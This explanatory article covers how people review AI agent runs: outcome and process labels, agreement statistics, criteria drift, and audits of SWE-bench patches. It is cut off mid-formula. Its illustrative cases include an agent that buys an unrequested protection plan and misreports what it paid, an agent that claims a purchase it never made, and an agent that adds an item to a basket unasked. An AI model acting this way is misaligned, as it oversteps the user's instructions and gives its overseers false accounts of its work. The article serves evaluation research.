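# Human review in the evaluation of AI agents: where it is needed and how the review screen shapes judgement

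## What reviewers of AI agents are asked to judge

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, that it uses to carry out a task over many steps. In human review, people judge whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did so in an acceptable way. Developers use these judgements to compare versions of an agent and to choose examples for further training. Most judging is now done by programs and other language models, because people are slower and more expensive. People still write the criteria, supply the labels that developers use to test automated graders, and check the results.

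Judging an agent is harder than judging a chatbot's answer because an agent books, buys, edits and deletes things, and its final message is only one piece of evidence about what it did.

### Runs and traces

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final state. The same agent can act differently on the same instruction, so evaluators often repeat a task several times. The *trace* is the record of a run: the agent's messages, its actions, the results its tools returned and any screenshots. Researchers also call it a transcript or a trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, a collection of reviewed traces from web agents, write it as a sequence:

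o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation of the browser at one step, r is the reasoning the model wrote before acting, and a is the action, such as a click or typed text. An observation contains a screenshot and two text versions of the page. One of these is the accessibility tree, an outline of the page's elements of the kind screen readers use.

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy one Marlow K2 kettle for no more than $40. The agent searches a shop's website, opens a listing at $31 and puts the kettle in the basket. On the checkout page, the shop has already ticked a box for a $6 two-year protection plan. The agent leaves the box ticked, pays $37 and tells the user it bought the kettle for $31. The trace contains perhaps a dozen screenshots, and the ticked box appears in one of them. The final state is an order for two items, the kettle and the protection plan.

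### Outcome, process and side effects

An *outcome label* is a verdict on whether the agent achieved the user's goal. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) phrase the question as "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" They assume that users forgive small things, such as a price rounded from $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested warranty. The user paid for one with the kettle, so the run fails by the paper's rules, even though the kettle is on its way and the total is under the limit.

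Lù and colleagues arrange the questions differently. Their reviewers say whether the actions achieved the goal, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it looped without making progress. An agent that buys irrelevant extra products gets a flag for side effects whether or not the reviewers judge it successful. The kettle run could therefore pass with a flag under this scheme and fail under the other, even though both sets of reviewers saw the same protection plan.

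A *process label* is a verdict on how well the agent acted, whatever the result. Rosset and colleagues derive it from a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply:

process score = points earned ÷ points available

A rubric for the kettle might give three points each for finding the right product, staying within the limit and placing the order. A fourth criterion, that the agent should report back if no kettle is available at that price, doesn't count towards the points earned or the points possible because the kettle was available. The agent scores 9/9 until someone notices the protection plan. If the grader then adds a three-point criterion for the side effect, on which the agent earns nothing, the score becomes 9/12, or 0.75. Rosset and colleagues set the pass threshold at 0.8,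 so the run fails on process as well. With a two-point criterion, it would have scored 9/11, or 0.82, and passed. The label therefore depends on how serious the grader considers a $6 plan to be.

Judgements of outcome and process differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. The table applies the rules of Rosset and colleagues to four possible endings of the kettle run.

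| How the run ends | Outcome | Process | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the kettle alone for $31 | Pass | Pass | None |
| The kettle is out of stock; the agent reports this and stops | Fail | Pass | None |
| The agent leaves the kettle in the basket and reports a purchase | Fail | Fail | None |
| The agent buys the kettle and the protection plan | Fail | Loses points according to seriousness | Unrequested purchase |

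A single pass-or-fail grade would be the same for the second and third endings, even though the agent behaved well in one and misreported its work in the other.

### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists three kinds of grader that developers can choose from: code-based, model-based and human. They differ in cost, consistency and how much of the run they examine.

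A *programmatic check* is a fixed test or rule. For the kettle, it could be a query to the shop's database for an order that includes a Marlow K2 and totals $40 or less. Other checks inspect a file, a web address or the results of software tests. A programmatic check is repeatable and takes few resources to run, but it tests only what its author specified. The query above passes the run with the protection plan because it doesn't require that the order contain nothing else. A rule can also be too strict. Lù and colleagues describe a question about the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The benchmark's rule accepts only the bare name, so it would reject a full sentence that correctly names Acadia National Park.

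An *automated judge* is a language model, or a system built on one, that reads a trace or product and grades it. Designers differ widely in which parts of the trace they give it. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a set of web tasks, gets the agent's final answer and the screenshots (only the last 30 by default), but not the full list of actions. WebJudge, a later system, uses the full list of actions and the screenshots it has scored as most relevant, and leaves out the final answer because the agent may have made it up. Agent Eval Refine uses the agent's reasoning and actions, but only the final state of the browser. If the shop's confirmation page does not itemise the order, a judge with those inputs gets no screenshot of the ticked box. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion, then checks the trace again for side effects.

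A *reviewer* is a person who judges a run or its product. Reviewers can have access to everything. For example, the six experts who worked for Lù and colleagues saw the screenshots, actions and reasoning in a custom interface, and could open the website itself when the screenshots left them unsure. Reviewers can also use knowledge that no trace contains, such as how annoyed a customer would be about the plan. But they can still miss evidence. Rosset and colleagues describe a trace with 47 screenshots as typical, and a reviewer can easily scroll past the one that matters. What the screen shows, and in what order, therefore affects what reviewers read.

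Any grader can accept a run that should fail, which is a *false pass*, or reject a run that should pass, which is a *false fail*. The database query gives a false pass on the kettle under the stricter outcome rule, and the exact-match rule gives a false fail on the Acadia answer. If a developer trains an agent on runs that a grader approved, false passes teach the agent to repeat mistakes, and false fails leave out good examples. False fails also make the agent look worse than it is.

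Researchers report these errors as rates with different denominators. The false pass rate is the share of runs that should fail but that the grader passes. Precision, which Lù and colleagues use as their main measure, is the share of the grader's passes that are correct. If 20 of 100 runs should pass, and the grader misjudges a tenth of those and a tenth of the rest, it passes 18 good runs and 8 bad ones. Its false pass rate is then 10 per cent, but its precision is only 69 per cent (18 out of 26).

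### The work that people do

People also have to define success before anyone can grade an agent's runs. They must decide, for example, whether the $40 limit includes delivery, or whether an agent succeeds if it books a restaurant table through a different website from the one the user asked for. Rosset and colleagues settle the second case by looking to the user's primary intent, which is to get a table at the restaurant, unless the user has said that the website matters. A different product team could reasonably choose otherwise, and data about the agent would not show which choice is right.

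Rubrics turn that definition into criteria. Language models can now draft them, but Rosset and colleagues found recurring faults in the drafts that people had to diagnose. Some drafts contained requirements the user never stated, such as a direct link to each event when the task was only to find a concert. Others had overlapping criteria, so the agent lost points several times for one early mistake. When the same model wrote and scored a rubric in one step, the criteria also drifted towards whatever the agent had done. The remedy was to write the rubric from the task alone, before reading the trace.

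People also produce *reference labels*, the human verdicts that count as correct when developers test an automated judge. False passes and false fails are defined by comparison with these labels, so mistakes in the labels lead to mistakes in identifying the judge's errors. When several reviewers label the same run, a project needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Rosset and colleagues use the majority verdict for outcome and the median rubric score for process.

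*Adjudication* is the process of resolving disagreements between reviewers. Lù and colleagues had their reviewers discuss ambiguous traces until they reached a clear label, while Rosset and colleagues used a third reviewer to break ties. Discussion may well improve the final label, but that label doesn't show how far the reviewers agreed beforehand. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement statistics, Artstein and Poesio follow the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in saying that a study of agreement needs verdicts reached independently. A project that wants both good labels and an accurate measure of agreement therefore has to save each reviewer's verdict before discussion begins.

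Reviewers audit graders by reading traces alongside their grades. A low score may reflect a weak agent, an unclear instruction or a check that rejects valid answers, and the score alone does not show which. Reading traces also helps people find failures that nobody had listed. Rosset and colleagues show a run in which the user wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part at two shops, and the agent added the part to a basket. The rubric had no criterion against this because its author had no reason to expect a purchase. Finding such a failure for the first time requires a grader who is asked to look beyond the rubric. Once a person has noticed it, a developer can write a check for it or instruct a judge to look for it.

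### Measuring agreement between graders

Reference labels are only as useful as they are repeatable, so studies usually report how often two reviewers give the same verdict. The plain percentage is easy to understand and hard to interpret, because some matches happen by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement is the rate at which the two reviewers would match if each gave the same proportion of passes but assigned them at random.

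When two reviewers agree on 88 of 100 runs, their kappa depends on how many runs each passes. If each passes 50, the probability that both pass a given run by chance is 0.5 × 0.5, and the probability that both fail it is the same, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.76. If each passes 90, chance agreement rises to (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

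| | Each passes 50 runs | Each passes 90 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 44 | 84 |
| Both fail | 44 | 4 |
| Reviewers disagree | 12 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The drop occurs because the reviewers usually agree about successes, which make up most of the set, but often disagree about failures. In the second column, each reviewer marks ten runs as failed, but they have only four of those in common.

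Raw agreement figures cannot be compared across studies. An agent that nearly always succeeds, or nearly always fails, will produce high agreement even among careless reviewers. Agreement also depends on the number of possible verdicts. Artstein and Poesio point out that two people choosing at random between two equally likely categories match half the time, and with three categories a third of the time. A study with a "partly successful" option will therefore tend to report lower agreement than one without it.

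Statisticians disagree about whether kappa overcorrects. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox and prefer the B-statistic. The two columns above score 0.77 and 0.86 on that measure, so the reviewers who share only four failures score higher. Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa because, in their view, reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, including the rare one. Their view suits agent review better when the purpose is to catch uncommon failures. However, kappa still changes with the pass rate, so a reader needs both numbers to interpret either.

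*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha extends the correction for chance agreement to any number of reviewers, to missing verdicts, and to scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones.

There is no settled threshold for a good score. According to Artstein and Poesio, a common medical convention calls values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial", while content analysts have generally wanted more than 0.8 and drawn only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. The reviewers' kappa of 0.76 is therefore substantial by the medical convention but would support only tentative conclusions in content analysis. A high value also doesn't prove that the verdicts are correct, since two people can make the same mistake. If both reviewers of the kettle run trust the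 agent's closing message and skip the checkout screenshot, they will wrongly agree that it bought exactly what the user wanted.

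## Agreement studies: how often reviewers of the same run disagree

In an agreement study, two or more reviewers label the same runs without seeing each other's verdicts, and researchers count how often the labels match. Most projects on agents do this while building a set of reference labels. Reviewers often start with some practice runs. Once the labels are in, researchers compute an agreement statistic and then settle the disagreements so that every run has one label.

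Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, applied this design to 931 runs by agents operating Android phones. Nine graduate students marked the runs as successes or failures, with two to four working independently on each. They could play the run as a video or step through its screenshots, and also saw the instruction, the actions and the agent's reasoning. On average, two reviewers of the same run agreed 88.4 per cent of the time. When reviewers disagreed, they discussed the run and chose a final label.

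Of the final labels, 52.8 per cent were successes. If individual reviewers passed about the same share of runs, chance agreement is about 0.50 and kappa is roughly (0.884 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.77. Studies of web agents have found similar levels of agreement. Rosset and colleagues cite raw agreement of 89.3 per cent among the experts who labelled traces for Lù and colleagues, and a kappa of about 0.70 between people judging WebVoyager tasks.

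### Results across studies

Rosset and colleagues found less agreement when they built CUAVerifierBench, a set of human labels for testing automated judges. They hired outside reviewers through the company Browserbase to label 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The reviewers practised on ten runs with known labels, then judged the outcome and process of each new run separately. On the 103 runs with two reviewers, the reviewers agreed about the outcome 79.6 per cent of the time (kappa 0.57) and about the process 72.8 per cent of the time (kappa 0.45).

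The paper gives these results as ranges, 0.53 to 0.57 for outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 for process. The two ends of each range come from different measurements, so the ranges are not margins of error. The outcome figure of 0.53 comes from a second round, after the reviewers had seen an automated judge's verdict. Raw agreement rose in that round, to 82.5 per cent, but kappa fell because the reviewers passed fewer runs, which raised chance agreement from about 0.53 to 0.63. The process figure of 0.36 comes from the first round but uses a different label, for which the researchers counted a reviewer's rubric score of 0.8 or more as a pass.

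Other studies cover smaller or larger pieces of an agent's work. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 320 workplace and everyday tasks, reports a kappa of 0.874 among three experts who scored 50 single turns, each one round of reasoning and action. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice and respond to risks. Three annotators labelled what an agent thought or did next at a risky point in a task.

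*FACT* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training agents that edit videos and spreadsheets. Its results are at the other extreme: graders scored finished videos without the traces, and Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.35. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) develops a vocabulary for describing what agents do. Two of the researchers tested it on sentences from research papers, so their result concerns the categories more than the difficulty of reading a trace.

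| Study | Material | Reviewers | Label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone runs | 9 graduate students, 2–4 per run | Success or failure | 88.4% |
| Rosset and colleagues | 103 web runs | 2 outside reviewers per run | Outcome, pass or fail | kappa 0.57 |
| | | | Process, pass or fail | kappa 0.45 |
| | | | Process, rubric score of at least 0.8 | kappa 0.36 |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 single turns | 3 experts | Four process scores per turn | kappa 0.874 |
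| Shang and colleagues | 84 actions | 3 annotators per item | Safe or unsafe | alpha 0.759 |
| | 77 actions | 3 annotators per item | Six types of response | alpha 0.729 |
| | 82 passages of reasoning | 3 annotators per item | Four levels of risk recognition | alpha 0.512 |
| Yan and colleagues | 36 finished videos | 3 graders | Five quality scores from 1 to 5 | alpha about 0.35 |
| Gao and colleagues | 20 sentences | 2 of the researchers | 10 actions | kappa 0.87 |
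| | | | 46 sub-actions | kappa 0.72 |

### Why the figures differ

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing two of them rarely isolates a cause. Comparisons within a study are more informative because the material and reviewers stay similar.

Rosset and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of agreement on outcome and on process, because the same people judged both on the same runs. A reviewer can often judge the outcome of a purchase by finding the confirmation page. To judge the process, the reviewer must also decide how much a clumsy search or a skipped filter should count against the agent. The two reviewers' rubric scores had a correlation of 0.62 and differed by 0.21 on average. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 differ by about that much but fall on opposite sides of the 0.8 threshold, so some of the disagreement about process comes from converting scores to pass or fail.

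Finer categories also tend to reduce agreement. Gao and colleagues used a tree of categories that divides an action such as "evaluating" into sub-actions, such as evaluating with or without a known answer. Two people who disagree on the action will also disagree on the sub-action, and two who agree on the action may still choose different sub-actions. Kappa fell from 0.87 for actions to 0.72 for sub-actions. On 20 sentences, that drop probably represents about three additional disagreements, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

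Agreement depends less on the number of categories than on how easily reviewers can tell them apart. Shang and colleagues' annotators agreed almost as well when sorting responses into six types as when choosing between safe and unsafe. The six types include carrying out the request, asking for confirmation and refusing, which are usually easy to distinguish from the agent's action. Alpha was much lower for risk recognition, although that scale has only four levels. Annotators must decide whether the agent merely mentioned a risky fact or treated it as a reason for concern, and the same sentence of reasoning can support either reading. Shang and colleagues deliberately included cases on which automated judges had split, so agreement on an ordinary sample might be higher.

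Shared training can improve agreement quickly. Before Gao and colleagues clarified their definitions, the same two people coded a batch of 15 sentences with kappas of 0.53 for actions and 0.48 for sub-actions. They then discussed unclear definitions for about an hour and a half, wrote explicit rules for the boundaries, and reached 0.87 and 0.72 on new sentences. The batches are too small to measure the improvement precisely. The coders had also helped to create the vocabulary, so outside reviewers might need more time to reach the same level.

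Rosset and colleagues' reviewers trained on ten runs but still did not reach high agreement. Wu and colleagues gave their experts only five practice turns but much more specific instructions. In one task, an agent has to reconcile sales records from three files. For efficiency, the rubric puts an agent that reads all three files in one call in the top band, and one that reads the same file twice in the middle band. An expert with that rubric needs little personal judgement and has only one turn to inspect. However, it is not entirely clear what the 0.874 measures, because the paper also gives this figure for the experts who wrote the first rubrics.

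Taste affects the grading of videos more than the grading of tasks with a factual answer. Yan and colleagues' graders used a shared rubric and watched the same complete videos, with nothing to indicate whether a person or an agent had made them. They still had to score qualities such as narrative coherence and the naturalness of the cuts. Everyone would count a black frame as a defect, but graders may disagree about whether a slow opening is dull. An alpha of 0.35 is far too low to treat any one grader's score as a reliable measure of a video's quality.

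### Sources of disagreement

Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them missed something. One of Rosset and colleagues' reviewers describes a task to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, so the reviewer initially trusted its choice, but a cheaper car was visible in the filtered results. In another trace, the agent reported that a model had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2 per cent, but the page it had read gave 2.8 per cent. These disagreements have a right answer, and a reviewer who finds the evidence can usually persuade one who missed it.

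Reviewers who have seen the same evidence can still disagree if the instruction is ambiguous. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent has correctly answered where NeurIPS 2025 is taking place if it leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City. Another of their tasks asks the agent to find the best men's face wash according to two magazines and buy it on Amazon. Under their rubric, the agent should stop before the final purchase because the user has not explicitly permitted it. Without this rule, a reviewer could reasonably fail the agent for not buying anything.

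The ambiguity can be present before an agent starts. Yan and colleagues had two editors check 42 cases from their video-editing benchmark, answering questions such as whether the request was realistic and whether a grader could judge each criterion from the finished video. The editors agreed on whether to accept a case in only 27 of the 42. About half of their verdicts were acceptances, so kappa was roughly 0.29, even though this was a yes-or-no decision by professionals. Yan and colleagues revised the ambiguous cases and checked them again, which takes less work than arguing about every run that a poor instruction produces.

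Reviewers can disagree when an obstacle outside the agent's control blocks it, such as a website that demands a login the agent doesn't have, because some grade the agent and others grade the result. Much of this disagreement goes away when reviewers label outcome and process separately, but they still have to decide whether the agent tried hard enough. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, giving up after a single failed attempt is the agent's fault, and finding the correct result through another source is a success.

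Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as good enough. ClawTrack includes a request to delete every task with "Test" in its title from a to-do list. Wu and colleagues require the agent to list the matching tasks and ask for confirmation first, and an agent that deletes them immediately scores zero. A reviewer could object that the user had already given a clear instruction. Reviewers may also differ about how much proof they need. The reviewer of the Porsche task had accepted an agent's list of services at several UPS locations because the services sounded normal for UPS, although no screenshot showed them.

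A single agreement figure combines all these causes, as does a count of the labels overturned when one project rechecks another's. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reread 30 runs that the reviewers for Lù and colleagues had marked as successful, and rejected eight. In one of them, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen a mattress with a mobile screenshot. The original reviewers seem to have missed evidence in that run, but other rejections may reflect stricter guidelines. The expert reread only runs marked as successful, so the result can't be used to estimate how many runs the original reviewers wrongly rejected.

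A useful agreement study records why reviewers disagreed as well as how often. Reviewers who missed evidence need a better display or more time, while an ambiguous task needs rewriting. If reviewers applied different standards, more careful reading will not resolve the disagreement, so someone has to choose a rule or accept more than one answer.

### Criteria drift

A reviewer's standards can change during grading. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who used a tool for evaluating language-model outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria, some of which depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The study concerned individual outputs, which are much shorter than agent traces.

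A reviewer for Rosset and colleagues reports a similar change. In one run, the agent opened the correct transit page and extracted the names of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, and the reviewer at first thought the result was close to correct. The reviewer then saw from the automated judge's assessment that the final answer never gave the user the list, and became more careful to distinguish finding information from delivering it. This is one person's account of a change prompted by a machine, so it can't show how common drift is, but it shows how a reasonable reviewer could grade the beginning and end of a set differently.

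Drift in reviewers' standards can lower agreement when they see the runs in different orders. One reviewer may see an undelivered answer on the third run and become stricter from then on, while another sees it on the eightieth. If everyone sees the runs in the same order, or discusses cases as they go, their standards may shift together. Agreement then stays high even though early and late labels reflect different standards.

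This complicates the advice to write a rubric from the task alone, because people may not recognise an important criterion until they have read several runs. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by revising their definitions on one batch, then keeping them fixed while measuring agreement on an unseen batch. Reviewers of agent runs can do the same with practice runs. If a new criterion still emerges later, they need to return to the runs they have already labelled.

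A direct test for drift is to have reviewers relabel some of their early runs without seeing their original verdicts, then compare the two sets of labels. Content analysts call this self-agreement *stability*. The figures in the table above compare reviewers with one another, so they would not show drift that the reviewers shared.

### One label or several

Evaluation teams usually adjudicate disagreements to one label because a benchmark has to count each run as a success or a failure, and a developer has to decide whether to train on it. Adjudication is most justified when a reviewer has missed evidence. Once one reviewer points out the cheaper Porsche that the other missed, there is no reason to keep the mistake as an alternative view.

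For such cases, discussion is better than a majority vote. If three people review the kettle run and only one notices the ticked box, the run wrongly passes by two votes to one. In a discussion, that reviewer can show the others the screenshot. But a confident or senior reviewer may prevail without better evidence, so anyone who gives way should be able to say what changed their mind.

Keeping several labels is most justified when reviewers have seen the same evidence but want different things. Yan and colleagues treat the disagreement about their videos as evidence of diverse preferences and reject a single aesthetic target for everyone. If three graders give a video 2, 4 and 5, the average of 3.7 hides that one grader disliked it. The to-do list is a similar case for agents that act on a user's behalf. If half of users want a confirmation step and half find it irritating, a single label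 makes a product decision look like a fact about the agent. Developers who test an automated judge against that label will count a defensible verdict that differs from it as an error.

Keeping the spread of verdicts also has drawbacks. Reviewers can disagree because of inattention as well as preference, and an outsider who sees two passes and one fail cannot tell which caused the disagreement. Three reviewers are also too few to estimate how a large group of users would divide.

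A third option is to leave contested cases out. Shang and colleagues exclude outputs from their main results when their panel of automated judges has no majority. They also compare human labels with those of a larger panel of five judges on 226 of the 243 samples. The other 17 lacked either a human reference label or a single most common verdict among the judges. Sixteen of them came from the risk recognition scale, on which the human annotators also agreed least. This suggests that more than one label was defensible in at least some of these cases, although poor judging could also split a panel.

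Leaving out the contested samples makes the remaining labels cleaner but the test easier. On risk recognition, the judges matched the human label in 68.2 per cent of the 66 remaining samples. If the 16 missing samples counted as mismatches, the rate would be about 55 per cent. A project that drops contested cases should therefore report how many it dropped and from which category, since an agent in use will still meet them.

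Much of the dispute disappears if reviewers discuss the evidence before anyone decides how to combine the labels. They can correct what they missed, then record any disagreement that remains. Adjudication works for questions of fact, such as whether an order contains one item or two, but it is better to keep several labels for matters of taste, such as whether a video is pleasant to watch. Questions of policy, such as when an agent should ask permission, are harder. A team may need one rule for its benchmark, but it should keep the dissenting verdicts as evidence that users may want a different one.

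### Mistakes that reviewers share

High agreement can hide shared mistakes, and an example with numbers shows how many.

Suppose two people review 100 runs, of which 40 are clear successes and 40 are clear failures. The other 20 are failures that look successful except for an error in one screenshot, which each reviewer misses four times out of five. If they miss errors independently, both will miss the error in about 13 runs, both will catch it in about one, and they will disagree on about six. Their raw agreement is 94 per cent and their kappa is 0.87, as high as almost any in the table, but about a quarter of the runs that both reviewers pass are failures. Adjudication will not correct those runs, because the reviewers agree on them.

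Training can prevent mistakes, but it can also teach reviewers to make the same ones. Reviewers who learn the same rule will agree more often, whether or not the rule suits the user. One team could learn to pass the kettle run and another to fail it, and the reviewers within each team could still agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1.

To find such errors, a project needs evidence beyond what its reviewers had in common. It can add runs with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch, or ask people outside the project to reread a sample of the runs that every reviewer passed. Where the final state is available, it can also compare the verdicts with the result of a programmatic check of that state.

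## Audits: what experts find when they re-examine automatically graded work

In an audit, experts re-examine work that a program or model has already graded, and researchers compare the two sets of verdicts. Much of the evidence comes from coding, where automated tests are common and some developers already judge others' work as part of their job. These developers, called *maintainers*, look after an open-source project and decide which proposed changes, or *patches*, to merge into it.

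Two of the audits concern SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how solutions are graded. Each problem pairs a reported issue with the patch that resolved it. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and its patch must pass two hidden sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other checks that the rest of the project still works.

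### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed these tests. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 issues. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

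The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, in private copies of the projects restored to their earlier state. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. Maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue, but a regression showed no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

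The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR attributes this partly to subjective judgement in the last stage of review. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90 per cent of the way to being mergeable on average, so they usually wanted finishing touches rather than a different solution. Projects' standards may also have changed since the original merge. With only 47 patches, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 54 to 80 per cent.

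METR treats 68 per cent as the best score a patch writer could expect from these maintainers, and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34 per cent of issues, its normalised score is 50 per cent. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because every human patch passes the tests. It counts patches that fail the tests as rejected by the maintainers.

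On average, the agents' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their normalised scores from the maintainers. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply approximately these averages:

| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 32 |
| Agents' patches, unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 |
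| Agents' patches, normalised | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 |

A gap remains even if the baseline estimate is off. The normalised gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 54 per cent, and about 29 points if it were 80 per cent. Dividing by the baseline assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes do, the true gap is larger.

The normalised gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one maintainer each, so the study cannot show whether their gaps came from weak tests or a strict reviewer.

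Maintainers rejected patches for failing to resolve the issue, for breaking other code, and for poor quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude 4 Opus scored higher on the tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was barely higher. Many of the test failures had been replaced by patches that worked but still needed editing for quality.

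METR notes that the review screen lacked the automated tests and style checks maintainers normally see, although METR told them the patches had passed a grader. It also notes that the agents had one attempt and could not revise, whereas human developers usually respond to comments before a project merges their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and it does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

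The study also includes no model newer than late 2025. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that at the current pace of progress even two- to tenfold gaps close quickly, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The 24-point figure may therefore be out of date for current agents.

### Faults in the tests

METR looked mainly at patches that had passed, so it could find false passes. OpenAI looked for false fails, starting with 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

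The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue does not mention, so an agent can fix the issue correctly and still fail because it chose another name. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

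The 138 problems were unusually hard for the model, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the 500, not counting any among the problems it did not recheck. Three experts had screened each problem when OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, but they missed many faults. OpenAI later used repeated attempts by a strong model to choose which problems to recheck.

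These faults mean that METR may be wrong to assume maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. That result is compatible with the faults, because a test that could reject a good patch may mostly receive bad ones. However, METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, so the true rate of wrong rejections could be higher.

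Passing a faulty test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. OpenAI read the model's reasoning trace and found that it had recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. The test result alone could not show whether the model had remembered the parameter or worked out the solution.

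OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, based on their instructions, tests and agents' attempts. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed.

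In one review, investigator agents inspected each project's files, ran tests and studied why earlier attempts had failed, repeating this several times for each task. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they could use the pipeline's analysis, which reduces the risk of anchoring. They could then consult the analysis before choosing a label, so the final labels are not fully independent of it.

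| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| As a share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| As a share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Main fault is tests that check too little, as a share of all tasks | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, and the agents and researcher in about 30. A reviewer can notice this fault only by thinking of a requirement that the tests leave out. Overly strict tests are easier to find, because good solutions fail them and the failure produces an error message.

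The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit does not measure how many broken tasks the filter missed. If 5 per cent of the 445 unflagged tasks were broken, the total would rise from the engineers' 34 per cent of the benchmark to 37 per cent. Tests that check too little may be especially common among the missed tasks, since they produce passes, which a filter is unlikely to flag. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks would give an estimate of how many broken ones the filter missed.

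### Professional work without a test

Much professional work, such as legal memos and advertisements, has no equivalent of a software test, so researchers have asked people in the relevant occupations to grade it.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and had experts grade the results on 220 of them. An expert received the request and two or more unlabelled products, one of them made by a professional, and ranked them. The researchers scored each comparison as 1 if the expert preferred the model's product, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

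agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

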